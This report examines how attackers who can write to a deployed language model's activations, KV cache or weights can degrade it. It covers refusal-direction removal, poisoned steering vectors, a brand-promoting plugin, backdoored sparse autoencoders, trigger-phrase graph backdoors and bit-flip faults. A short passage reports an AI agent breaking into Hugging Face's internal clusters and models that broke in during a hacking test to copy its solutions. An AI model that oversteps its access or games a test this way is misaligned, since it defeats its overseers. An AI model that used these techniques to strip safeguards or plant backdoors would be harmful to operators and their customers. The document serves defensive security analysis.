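# Offense and defense when attackers can write to a deployed model's activations

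## What does it mean to write to a model's activations?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. To do this, it computes layers of intermediate numbers, called activations. How it computes them depends on another set of numbers, the weights, which are set during training and stay the same from one text to the next. Most users control only the text they send the model, called the prompt. Someone with write access can change the activations or the weights, and so alter what the model does without changing the prompt.

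Researchers routinely change a model's activations to study how it works. These changes count as tampering when the model's developer did not intend them. The defender's options then depend on who is running the model, even if the changes are identical. The attacker may be running it, as when someone takes an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download and run) and removes a behaviour that the developer trained in. The victim may also be running it, as when a company serves a model to customers from a machine whose memory an outsider has gained access to.

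### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. It starts by looking each token up in a table, where it finds a list of numbers, the token's embedding. This list is a vector, and it becomes the starting value of the token's residual stream, written h from here on. The model then takes h through its layers in order. Leaving aside some details, such as how the model keeps track of word order, each layer makes two additions:

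a = h + Attention(h and the vectors of all earlier tokens)

h_next = a + MLP(a)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a small network that works on one token at a time. Both add to h instead of replacing it, so the residual stream is a running total that every later layer reads. After the last layer, the model converts the final h into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure for the new token.

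Interfering in the middle of the model is effective because h is a running total. If someone adds a vector to h at layer 10 of a 32-layer model, the remaining layers all compute from the altered total, and nothing in the design distinguishes the added vector from the model's own computations.

For every token, each attention layer computes a key, which is used to determine how much attention later tokens pay to it, and a value, which is the content passed to those tokens. The program keeps the keys and values in memory, in the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for the whole text at every step.

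### How long a change lasts

An attacker can therefore write in three places, and how long the change lasts depends on the place. The word "request" below means one prompt and the model's answer to it.

| Where the change lands | What it affects | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | The rest of that request | The request finishes |
| KV cache of a single request | Later tokens in that request | The request finishes |
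| KV cache of a shared opening text | Every request that begins with that text | The program drops the cached block |
| Weights | Every request | Someone reloads the weights |

The first row needs a qualification, because an activation exists only momentarily, but the keys and values the model derives from it stay in the KV cache. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), a study of hardware faults in language models, describes how errors in the activations flow into this cache during normal operation. A single disturbance early in a request can therefore affect everything after it.

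Someone can also write to the cache directly. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes changing the stored keys and values once, after the model has processed the prompt, so that all later tokens read the altered entries. The usual method edits the residual stream at every token, and the effects can build up across layers and tokens until the text deteriorates. The one-time edit avoids this buildup. Values tolerate editing better than keys. In *Knowledge Packs* (2026), arithmetic on the keys cut coherence to 27%, because the model rotates each key according to its position in the text and sums of differently rotated vectors are meaningless. The model does not rotate values, and steering through them worked.

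The third row of the table comes from prefix caching. Many requests to a commercial service open with the same text, typically the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), and the serving program can save the keys and values for this opening and reuse them. *Automatic Prefix Caching*, from the documentation for vLLM, describes how this widely used open-source serving program divides the cache into blocks and labels each block with a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of its tokens and the tokens before it. The hash does not include the stored keys and values, so if someone alters them, the label still matches and the next request with the same opening reads the altered block. An edit to activations can therefore also outlive its request, if it happens while the model is processing an opening that the program then caches for others.

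Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, measured this persistence. They flipped single bits in shared blocks on two models of 8 billion parameters and followed 24,000 later requests. The effect did not fade, and the number of altered answers grew in proportion to the number of requests. Requests with a different opening were unaffected. Since vLLM drops the least recently used blocks first, the blocks for a popular opening can stay in memory indefinitely. The experiment assumed an attacker who could flip any chosen bit. The faults were injected in software, and a hardware attack on a particular cache block had not been demonstrated, so the experiment does not show how easily anyone could cause such damage.

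### The two basic edits

Most studies of write access use one of two operations on h. The first adds a vector v, the steering vector, multiplied by a number α that sets the strength:

h′ = h + αv

The second removes whatever part of h points along v, where v has length one:

h′ = h − (v·h)v

The dot product v·h (the sum of the products of matching entries) measures how far h extends in the direction of v. Real residual streams have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. Suppose h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The dot product is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

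Adding with α = 3 gives (2 + 1.8, 1 + 2.4) = (3.8, 3.4), and the extent along v rises from 2 to 5. Removing gives (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6), and the extent along v falls to 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. The removal formula requires v to have unit length. With v = (3, 4), which points the same way but has length five, the formula would give (−28, −39), far past the correct result.

For this h, adding αv with α = −2 would have produced the same result as removal, but for others it would not. Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, while removal subtracts the activation's own component along v, which may be zero. Anyone who knows αv can reverse an addition by subtracting it. Removal can't be reversed from the result alone, because the component along v is lost. For example, (2, 1) and (−0.4, −2.2) both become (0.8, −0.6).

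### The refusal direction

The best-known use of these edits concerns refusal, the trained habit of declining harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the residual-stream activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. They did this at every layer and at several token positions, and kept the resulting vector that worked best on separate validation prompts.

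Removing that direction at every layer and every token sharply reduced refusals on 100 harmful instructions. Adding the vector at a single layer increased refusals, and one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga, giving the reason that yoga can be dangerous. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics changed little for most models, but accuracy consistently fell on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

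Arditi and colleagues also showed that the same removal can be made in the weights. If W is a matrix whose output a layer adds to the residual stream, replacing it with W − vvᵀW removes the component of that output along v. Making this change to every such matrix is mathematically equivalent to editing the activations at every step, except that the change persists in the weights file. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the edited Qwen 7B had an attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the model did what the attacker wanted) of 79%. For Llama-2 7B, the rate was 23% with the developer's default system prompt and 80% without it. An attacker who runs the model can leave out the system prompt, so the 80% figure is the relevant one for that attacker.

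The finding held up, but later work showed that more than one direction can control refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging, and found cones of directions that all control refusal. A cone is the set of directions made by mixing several basic ones in non-negative amounts. They also found that two directions at right angles can still interfere with each other, because later layers may mix what was separate in earlier ones.

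Removing more directions can remove more refusal. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), removing one averaged direction raised the attack success rate on Qwen2.5 7B from 1% to 65%. The paper's own method reached 77% with one direction, 75% with three and 96% with five. Removing up to ten random directions changed nothing in two larger models, which rules out the explanation that removing any set of directions this size would weaken their refusal. That explanation remains possible for the smallest model tested, where random removals roughly doubled compliance.

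In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, questions with missing information and requests beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed clearly, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean identical, 0 unrelated). But adding any of them had much the same effect. The models refused more prompts, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mainly changed how they refused. For most categories, removing the direction turned fewer than a quarter of refusals into answers. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories turned 87% of refusals into answers in Qwen, 70% in Llama and 81% in Gemma. The 2024 result may therefore be strong partly because it averaged over a broad mix of harmful prompts.

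It is less clear why refusal is so concentrated. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) traces this to training examples that nearly all begin with the same few words, though its evidence comes from one model with a billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues, as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), distinguish a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, so a model that has stopped refusing may still represent a request as harmful.

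As of November 2026 the dispute is unresolved. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reviews it and points out that even if refusal occupies several dimensions, an attacker may not need to remove more than one. The paper also compares older and newer releases, and finds that removal has become harder for some models but not for others. The several-directions view is safer for a defender to assume, because a defence that guards only one direction leaves the others open to attack.

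### Prompting, reading and writing

Writing to a model's activations means replacing some of them with numbers that the model did not compute. Reading means observing the activations without changing them. A person who prompts a model chooses the tokens, and the model computes its activations from those tokens in the normal way.

*Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference between reading activations and writing to them. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B two-choice questions and instructed it to withhold the answer. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations, recovered the hidden answer every time, but it only read the activations, and the model still never gave the answer. The researchers then copied in the activations at one token position from a run in which the model was free to answer, and the model gave the correct answer.

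Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that adding a vector to an activation almost surely produces one that no prompt could produce. If prompt length is limited, the number of possible prompts is finite, so the activations they can reach are isolated points in a continuous space. Shifting one of these points by a vector lands on another with probability zero. The proof covers vectors computed from averages of the model's own activations, such as the refusal direction. Even a vector chosen to force a match at one token fails to match at the next. Mishra and colleagues conclude that a successful attack through the activations does not by itself show that customers who can only send prompts could do the same.

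That caution is sound, but the theorem concerns exact equality, which an attacker rarely needs. A prompt that moves the activations roughly the right way may produce the same harmful answer. Arditi and colleagues found that, in a small Qwen model, adding a certain string of odd characters to the end of a harmful request suppressed the refusal direction, and the activations then closely resembled those for harmless requests. Write access lets an attacker make such changes directly and reliably, and create states that no prompt can produce, but a prompt may still be able to produce the same behaviour.

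### The offense-defense balance

Whether write access favours attackers depends on the costs of attack and defense, and the terms for comparing them come from the study of war. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) informally describes the offense-defense balance as the relative ease of carrying out and defending against attacks. One of the paper's measures divides what the defender spends by the least an attacker must spend to reach a chosen level of success, so a higher ratio means an easier attack. If the defender spends $1 million, the ratio is one third when the attacker needs $3 million and ten when the attacker needs only $100,000.

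Two features of their account also apply to language models. First, the balance depends on the objective and the actors, so no single figure covers all "attacks on activations". Making a model talk nonsense and making it quietly give wrong advice are different objectives that require different amounts of spending. Second, the balance shifts with the level of spending. A wall along half a border gives much less than half the protection of a complete one, because an attacker can walk around it.

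Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, apply the idea to published research, and ask whether an effective fix exists and how hard it is to distribute. For ordinary software, a patch often takes only weeks to write, closes the hole completely, and reaches users through automatic updates. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming the same of AI, and ask whether a weakness is superficial or lies in the fundamentals of the system. The residual stream's weakness seems fundamental, because layers work by adding to a shared total. A patch may keep intruders from reaching that total, but the stream will still accept additions.

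For a deployed model, the offense-defense balance compares the resources needed for a successful attack with those needed to prevent or undo it. The definition includes undoing because an easy attack matters far less if recovery is even easier. Attacks can be very cheap for someone who already has the weights. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost of removing refusal from a 70-billion-parameter model at under $5.

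### Degradation, repair and rollback

Tampering can cause degradation, the loss of wanted behaviour, which may be an ability, accuracy or a safeguard (a trained behaviour or an external filter meant to prevent harmful use). An operator can respond with repair, which means changing the tampered model further until it behaves as wanted again, or with rollback, which means discarding the tampered state and loading a trusted copy.

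In the two-number example, h is (0.8, −0.6) after the removal. To repair it, the operator has to add back a component of 2 along v, but that number can't be worked out from the damaged vector. Rollback doesn't require it. The operator discards the damaged state and runs the same prompt through clean weights, which produces (2, 1) again. For a poisoned cache block, this means deleting the block and recomputing it, and for damaged weights it means reloading the file. The work involved depends on the size of what the operator reloads or recomputes, and hardly on how subtle the tampering was. Evidence that refusal takes wider edits to restore than to remove, such as that of Liu and colleagues, therefore applies to repair and doesn't change how much work rollback takes.

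Rollback works only if the operator notices the tampering, has a copy that the attacker has not touched, and controls the machine. It cannot recall answers that customers have already received. When the attacker runs the model, the developer cannot load the original onto the attacker's machine, even with an intact copy.

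## Who can gain write access to a running model?

An attacker who has a large model's weights and a machine to run them on can remove refusal for only a few dollars in computing time. Other attackers must first gain access to someone else's copy, for instance by supplying a component that the operator installs or by breaking into the server.

| Attacker | Victim | What the attacker can change | Who could notice |
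|---|---|---|---|
| A person running downloaded weights | The developer, whose safeguards disappear, and anyone harmed by the result | Everything | Nobody, unless the person publishes the edited model |
| A supplier of steering vectors or other add-ons | People who install the add-on, and their customers | Activations at the layers where the add-on works, and sometimes the whole machine | The people who install it, or the site that hosts it |
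| Someone who alters the model's computation graph | The operator who deploys the file | The operations that produce the activations | An operator who compares the whole file with a trusted copy |
| An intruder on the inference server | The operator and its customers | Everything on that server, including the text of the answers | The operator's security staff, or customers who see odd answers |
| Another tenant on the same GPU | The neighbouring operator and its customers | Whatever memory the tenant can disturb | The cloud provider or the neighbouring operator |

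Someone who downloads an open-weight model has complete write access from the start. The developer cannot see the machine, and the user can delete any check shipped with the model. Such tampering is already routine. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the model-sharing site hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated". "Abliterated" usually means that someone has removed the refusal direction, though a tag does not prove which method the uploader used.

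### Suppliers of steering vectors

An operator who wants a model to change its tone or refuse more often can download a steering vector instead of computing one. The vector's supplier then decides what the operator's program adds to the residual stream, without ever accessing the machine it runs on.

The supplier may not have to provide the vector, because people also share the example texts from which others compute vectors. In *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) altered 4–6% of the tokens in such texts. The resulting vectors kept their advertised effect on harmless prompts but also weakened refusal. Over eight combinations of model and steering goal, the attack success rate was 20–55%, 19 to 51 percentage points above the rate with clean vectors. A user who checks a supplied vector by recomputing it from the supplied texts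 will get the same poisoned vector, so a match is little evidence that the vector is safe.

In *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how well steering software protects its users from a malicious supplier. They audited eight open-source libraries and formats: steering-vectors, IBM's activation-steering, repeng, pyreft, vLLM-Lens, EasySteer, rotalabs-steer and the control vectors of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. All eight had the same three weaknesses.

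All of these libraries let a plugin (an add-on file that the library loads) read and write the residual stream at any layer, with no limit on the size of the change. None of them uses digital signatures or hashes, so a user can't tell whether a plugin comes from its named author or whether someone has changed it since. They also don't monitor the residual stream for anomalies while the model is running or log what a plugin does.

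Steering libraries need some write privileges because their purpose is to write to the residual stream. A library could still confine each plugin to the layers it declares and cap the size of what it adds. More seriously, the audit found that four of the eight libraries can run arbitrary code when they load a file, which could give the file's supplier control of the user's machine as well as the model's activations.

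### The brand-promoting plugin

Yan and colleagues then built a malicious plugin to test how much a supplier could do through activations alone. They assumed the attacker is an ordinary plugin developer with consumer-grade hardware, who uploads files to a public site and has no access to the victims' machines. The developer doesn't know which model a user will run or what the user will ask, but can prepare versions for the popular models in advance.

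The plugin was advertised as a way to make models refuse harmful requests more reliably, but its hidden purpose was to promote a brand when users asked neutral shopping questions. The researchers tested it on five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and with six brands: Coca-Cola, Pepsi, Nike, Adidas, Tesla and Mercedes. They counted an attack as successful if the answer mentioned the target brand. The brand columns below show averages over the six brands, calculated from the paper's results.

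| Model | Brand mentions without plugin | Brand mentions with plugin | Refusals without plugin | Refusals with plugin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31% | 81% | 74% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 94% | 84% | 98% |
| Mistral 7B | 31% | 81% | 16% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 75% | 96% | 98% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 36% | 77% | 92% | 96% |

A user who tested the plugin's advertised function would therefore have found that it worked well. In one comparison, it refused all the harmful requests, compared with 94% and 92% for two published methods designed only to strengthen refusal.

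The paper's headline figure is an attack success rate of up to 97.8%, for Coca-Cola on Llama 3.1 8B, although Nike reached 100% on the same model. Without the plugin, that model already mentioned Coca-Cola in 27% of its answers. The effect was largest for Mercedes on Llama 3.1 8B, where mentions rose from 9% to 96%, and smallest for Adidas on Qwen 2.5 14B, where they rose from 53% to 71%. All these rates are multiples of 1/45, so each is probably based on only 45 questions. The overall pattern is still clear, because mentions rose in all 30 combinations of model and brand.

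Yan and colleagues also propose a runtime defense that suppresses unusual additions to the residual stream, and report that it cut the attack success rate by 80%. This number is hard to interpret because the paper does not break it down by model or brand, and because an 80% cut would take the Coca-Cola figure from 97.8% to about 20%, which is below the 27% for the untouched model. Perhaps the defense suppresses mentions of the brand in general, or the researchers measured the reduction in some other way. The paper also doesn't report whether the plugin's refusal function still worked with the defense running. An operator who installed the plugin for its refusals would need to know this, because blocking every addition to the residual stream would have the same effect as uninstalling the plugin.

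### Backdoored sparse autoencoders

Some add-ons are small networks. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, consists of an encoder E, which turns an activation h into a long list z of mostly zeros, and a decoder D, which turns z back into an approximation of h:

z = E(h)

ĥ = D(z)

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) encodes a model's activation h as a vector z, and its decoder turns z into ĥ, an approximation of h. Ideally, each entry of z stands for a recognisable concept, so researchers use SAEs to see which concepts are active inside a model. They also steer models by changing an entry of z and replacing h with the resulting ĥ in the residual stream. The later layers then compute from ĥ, so whoever made the decoder controls what those layers receive.

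In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who publishes an altered sparse autoencoder (SAE) and has no further contact with the victim. This attacker can't change the model's weights or the victim's code. The researchers retrained only the SAE's decoder to make models add a harmless "Hello World" print statement to the programs they write. They inserted the altered SAE at one layer at a time and tested the models on 139 held-out programming tasks. The median insertion rate across layers was 92% for Gemma 3 4B and 88% for both Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B. With the original SAE, or with none, the models never added the statement.

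The rate depended heavily on the choice of layer. It fell to 50% at the worst layer of Llama and reached 99% at the best layers of Gemma. In a second version, the models were supposed to add the line if the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not if it gave 2023. This worked for 98.6% of tasks at one early layer of Gemma, but for only 8% four layers later.

A user who inspects the SAE in the usual way could miss the alteration. The encoder is unchanged, so a given activation still produces the same z, and the standard scores for steering quality barely changed at the nine layers the researchers checked. However, the tampering left traces at some layers. At one layer of Qwen, a measure of how well the SAE preserves the model's predictions dropped from 77% to 60%, which a user could have detected if they had the original SAE for comparison.

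This attack probably has little practical reach for now, because inserting even an unmodified SAE can degrade a model's performance. Llama 3.1 8B solved 68% of the programming tasks without an SAE and a median of 20% with the original SAE inserted. Hardly anyone selling a coding assistant would accept that loss, so the likely victims are researchers.

### Backdoors in the computation graph

Operators often convert a model into a deployment file, such as one in the common ONNX format, that contains the weights and a computation graph. The graph lists the operations to perform and the connections between them. Someone who can alter it can add an operation that edits the activations without changing any weights.

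Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025), in *ShadowLogic*, assumed an attacker who can write to the model file before the operator deploys it. They added operations to Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.2 3B that suppressed refusal if a secret phrase appeared in the prompt, and otherwise left the model's behaviour unchanged. With this backdoor active, the attack success rate on a standard set of harmful requests rose from 0% to 62% for Phi-3 and to 70% for Llama. Answers took about 1.2% longer, which few operators would notice.

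An attacker could tamper with the file and later use the service as an ordinary customer who knows the phrase. The service would then decline harmful requests from everyone except the attacker.

Comparing the weights with a trusted copy doesn't reveal the backdoor, because the weights match. Schulz and colleagues point out that ONNX has no built-in integrity check for the graph and recommend that operators hash or sign the whole graph. This requires a trusted version of the converted file. If a third party did the conversion, the developer's hash of the original file can't be used to verify the converted one.

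### Intruders and neighbours on the server

An inference server runs a model and answers customers' requests. An intruder who takes full control of the server can change the weights in memory, the activations, the KV cache and the finished answers, and may be able to edit the logs.

Until August 2025, a chain of flaws in Triton, NVIDIA's popular open-source inference server, could have let a remote attacker gain write access to a running model without a password. The security company Wiz found the flaws, and its *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* explains that the chain began with an error message that disclosed the name of a private memory region. Wiz reported the flaws in May 2025, and NVIDIA published a fix on August 4. An attacker could have manipulated the model's answers or stolen the model and customers' data. Wiz reports no real attacks that used the chain. Another Triton flaw was disclosed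 in September. Its public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-23316* (2025), lists data tampering among the possible effects and no known exploitation.

Researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI endpoints exposed on the internet, only 2% of which had an authentication gate (Paganini, 2026, *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*). Being able to send requests to a server doesn't by itself give someone write access, but it is all an attacker needs to exploit a flaw like the one in Triton.

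Cloud providers may also let several customers share a machine, or even one GPU, the processor that does most of a model's arithmetic. They commonly separate customers' programs with containers, which are software partitions. Wiz mentions two earlier flaws in NVIDIA's software that let a program escape from its container. A customer who escapes may be in much the same position as an intruder on the server. One who can't escape would have to cause hardware faults that disturb a neighbour's memory. Yamamoto and Matsuura only simulated such faults, so the evidence for this route is weaker than for the others.

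### Compromises in 2025 and 2026

Attackers broke into AI infrastructure several times in 2026, but they mostly wanted passwords and computing time. LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from applications to models, was a frequent target. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), two malicious versions of LiteLLM were available on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, for about 40 minutes on March 24. These versions collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets. Arghire reported in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (2026) that attackers got malicious LiteLLM packages onto PyPI again in October, and also onto Docker, another channel for distributing software.

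Between those two incidents, *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) described break-ins at exposed gateways by attackers who stole credentials and mined cryptocurrency. According to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026), Wiz set up decoy servers and recorded attacks on them with similar aims, along with some prompt injection (planting instructions in text that a model will read).

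A gateway handles prompts and answers as text. An intruder there could change what customers read, but the activations are on another machine unless the operator runs the model and gateway together. Stolen cloud keys are a more plausible way to reach the model, since they may give access to the machines that hold the weights. But thieves seem to prefer quicker profits. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for access to models and criminals who run up large cloud bills for their victims.

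The intrusion that came closest to the models themselves happened at Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an AI agent ran code on a data-processing machine, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company found no evidence that the agent had tampered with public models or datasets. OpenAI (2026) then disclosed that its own models had broken in during a test of their hacking ability to copy the test's solutions. Hugging Face's account does not make clear whether the agent could have altered the hosted models.

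Criminals also use model hubs to spread ordinary malware. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a fake copy of an OpenAI release that installed data-stealing software on Windows machines. The fake had over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. In November 2026 the security company JFrog found a fake Llama model whose files contained a credential stealer instead of weights. JFrog knew of no real victims, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026).

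Of these cases, the Triton flaws most clearly exposed running models to alteration, though there is no report that anyone exploited them. The Hugging Face intrusion may have exposed stored models. The other cases put credentials, money and users' computers at risk, and models only indirectly. None of the reports describes an attacker changing the activations of a model that someone else was running. All such attacks described so far come from experiments. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened outside experiments, because operators using any of the eight steering libraries that Yan and colleagues audited would have no log of what a plugin did, so they might have nothing to report.

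### Could the attacker simply replace the model?

An intruder with full control of a server has little need to touch the activations. They could load a different model, rewrite the answers on their way to the customer, or add a line to the system prompt telling the model to recommend Mercedes. Any of these is simpler than computing a steering vector. Replacing text is also more reliable, since the brand plugin failed in almost a fifth of cases and the ShadowLogic backdoor in about a third. The objection is therefore correct for this intruder, and the operator's main task is to keep them off the server. The objection also applies to a supplier whose victims use one of the four libraries that can run code from a file, because that supplier has the same options. For example, the makers of the fake repositories on Hugging Face could run code on users' machines and used it to steal data.

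Attackers with only partial access may be able to influence a model's output only through its activations. The publisher of a backdoored sparse autoencoder (SAE) cannot run code on the victim's server or see prompts, and neither can someone who poisons the example texts for a steering vector. A tenant who could flip bits in a neighbour's cache, but not escape from the container, would also be unable to rewrite answers directly.

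Shared add-ons also let an attacker reach more victims. A malicious supplier can upload one file that users install themselves, even on servers that no outsider could break into, whereas an intruder has to break into each operator's systems and loses access when the operator fixes the vulnerability. Add-ons also make rollback harder, because the problem returns if an operator reloads clean weights and then loads the same add-on. The operator has to identify the add-on as the cause.

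Leaving the weights unchanged gives the attacker a further, limited advantage. If an operator regularly compares the weights with a trusted copy, the check will detect a substituted model but not a malicious plugin or an altered graph. It would also miss a program that rewrites the model's answers, but to rewrite them convincingly for any question a customer might ask about cars, that program would more or less have to be a language model itself. An activation edit needs no such program because the victim's own model generates the altered answers. The attacker could also promote a brand by adding a line to the system prompt, at the risk that the operator reads it. This is a much less dependable way to remove refusal, because developers train models to decline harmful requests even when the prompt contains instructions to comply.

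## How little interference is enough to spoil a model's behaviour?

Flipping a single bit can be enough to make a language model produce gibberish. An attacker who wants a subtler result usually has to choose the change more carefully, make a larger one, or accept that the attack works only some of the time.

Interference can degrade a model in three ways. The model can collapse visibly, repeating itself, producing meaningless text or getting nearly everything wrong, and its users soon notice. It can give plausible wrong answers that look like its ordinary mistakes. Or it can lose a safeguard, so that it works as well as before but also answers harmful requests.

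People who run a downloaded model themselves have no reason to make it worse at its job, but some want to remove its safeguards. An attacker who interferes with somebody else's server might want any of these outcomes. In that case, a collapse probably does the least lasting harm, because the operator will notice it and reload a clean copy, while plausible wrong answers can continue for as long as nobody checks them.

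### Visible collapse

Computers often store each of a model's numbers in 16 bits, using a form of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, several give the exponent (the scale of the number) and the rest give the mantissa (its digits). The effect of flipping a bit depends mainly on its position. For a weight of 0.75 in FP16, a common 16-bit format, the results range from trivial to enormous:

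| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest bit of the mantissa | 0.7505 |
| Highest bit of the mantissa | 0.5 |
| Sign | −0.75 |
| Highest bit of the exponent | 49,152 |

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) caused such flips in real hardware. Their attacker is a customer who shares an NVIDIA A6000 GPU with the victim and can run ordinary programs on it. The attack uses Rowhammer, in which accessing one row of memory very frequently disturbs bits in nearby rows. Lin and colleagues assumed that the GPU's error correction was off.

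In a test of five image classifiers with 16-bit weights, flipping the highest exponent bit of a single weight cut average accuracy from 71% to about 0.1%. One classifier, ResNet50, fell from 80% to 0.02%. Flips in the mantissa changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. These figures are the worst of 50 attempts, each on a different weight. For one of the exponent flips, however, eight attempts were enough to remove over 99% of the classifiers' accuracy on average.

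For language models, much of the evidence comes from simulations in which researchers flip bits in software. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) assumes an attacker who can write to the stored weights but has no data and can't run the model. Two chosen sign flips reduced Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on 50 mathematics questions from 78% to 0%. The model kept repeating an offer to help with the solution.

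Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only a few of its many subnetworks. The two flips were in different subnetworks, but Galil and colleagues suggest that the damage still spreads because attention passes the corrupted activations to later tokens. Another model they tested, with 8 billion parameters, needed 17 chosen sign flips to bring its score to zero, even when the attacker could run the model once to help choose them.

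*SBFA* (2025) also reports that flipping a single chosen bit reduced accuracy to near zero in most cases, although some attacks confined to 8-bit integer weights needed up to seven flips. Integers have no exponent, so a flip can't enlarge an integer weight nearly as much as a floating-point one.

A few weights matter far more than the rest. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports the effect of zeroing weights that earlier work had identified as critical. In OLMo-7B, this raised perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 9.59 to 42,024. Accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, so such a test can hide a collapse that would be obvious in free text. In five other models, zeroing weights chosen by size alone had no measurable effect.

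Random bit flips are much less dangerous than chosen ones, unless they hit an exponent. Qwen3-30B-A3B still scored 70% after 27 random sign flips, but in one run a single random exponent flip left it at 6%. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports a test on OPT-125M, a small model, with random flips at a rate of three per 10,000 bits, which must mean many thousands of flips. Perplexity passed 100 in only 26 of 500 trials, and in most trials it stayed close to normal.

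The position of the bit also matters in the KV cache. In their earlier study, Yamamoto and Matsuura ran 2,400 trials on Qwen3-8B, flipping one bit of a shared block in each. Collapse occurred in 176 trials, and 127 of those came from flipping the highest exponent bit. In 325 trials, no answer changed. In the other 1,899, some or all of the answers changed but mostly still read like normal text.

### Plausible wrong answers

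A changed answer can still be a good one. In one of those trials, the clean model recommended labelling a picture of an atom with a name such as "Hydrogen" or "Helium". After the flip it recommended "Hydrogen" or "Oxygen", which is just as good.

Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, scored the answers to find out how often the changes do harm. They again ran Qwen3-8B with vLLM, and every request opened with the same system prompt. They flipped one bit at a time in the stored values for that prompt, at 30 randomly drawn positions. They flipped only the sign bit and the highest mantissa bit, which rarely causes collapse. They tested 188,340 combinations of a flip and a question. The rates below are for the mantissa bit and cover only questions that the model answered correctly without a flip.

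| Task | Answers that changed | Answers that became wrong | Share of changes that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 13% | 0.29% | 0.023 |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 64% | 3.8% | 0.060 |
| Short trivia questions | 0.53% | 0.31% | 0.59 |

The sign bit gave almost the same results, with harmful shares of 0.019 for code and 0.60 for trivia.

The trivia figure is not alarming in context. An answer of a few words seldom changes, but when it does, the change usually affects the fact itself. The scoring also counted some misspelled or reworded names as wrong, and by the researchers' own reading the share for trivia is nearer 0.47. Interference did the most damage per request on reasoning questions, where about one correct answer in 26 became wrong.

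Ordinary operation also changes answers, because a server processes several requests together and the rounding varies slightly with the grouping. Regrouping requests without any flip changed 11% of the code answers, almost as many as a flip did, but made none of them wrong. On the reasoning questions, regrouping made 1.5% of answers wrong and a flip made 3.8% wrong, so a flip does more harm than this routine variation, but on a similar scale.

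The harm was also concentrated on questions where the model was already unreliable. Yamamoto and Matsuura sampled 16 answers to each question from the undamaged model and called the question fragile if any answer was wrong. On trivia, 11% of the questions were fragile, and they accounted for every harmful change. On reasoning, half the combinations involved fragile questions, and these accounted for 627 of the 659 harmful changes.

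An operator who watches only the answers would therefore see a few more of the usual mistakes. Some are easy to catch, since 303 of the 659 harmful reasoning answers lacked the closing tag the prompt required. A checksum of the cached block is a better way to catch the others than the text of the answer.

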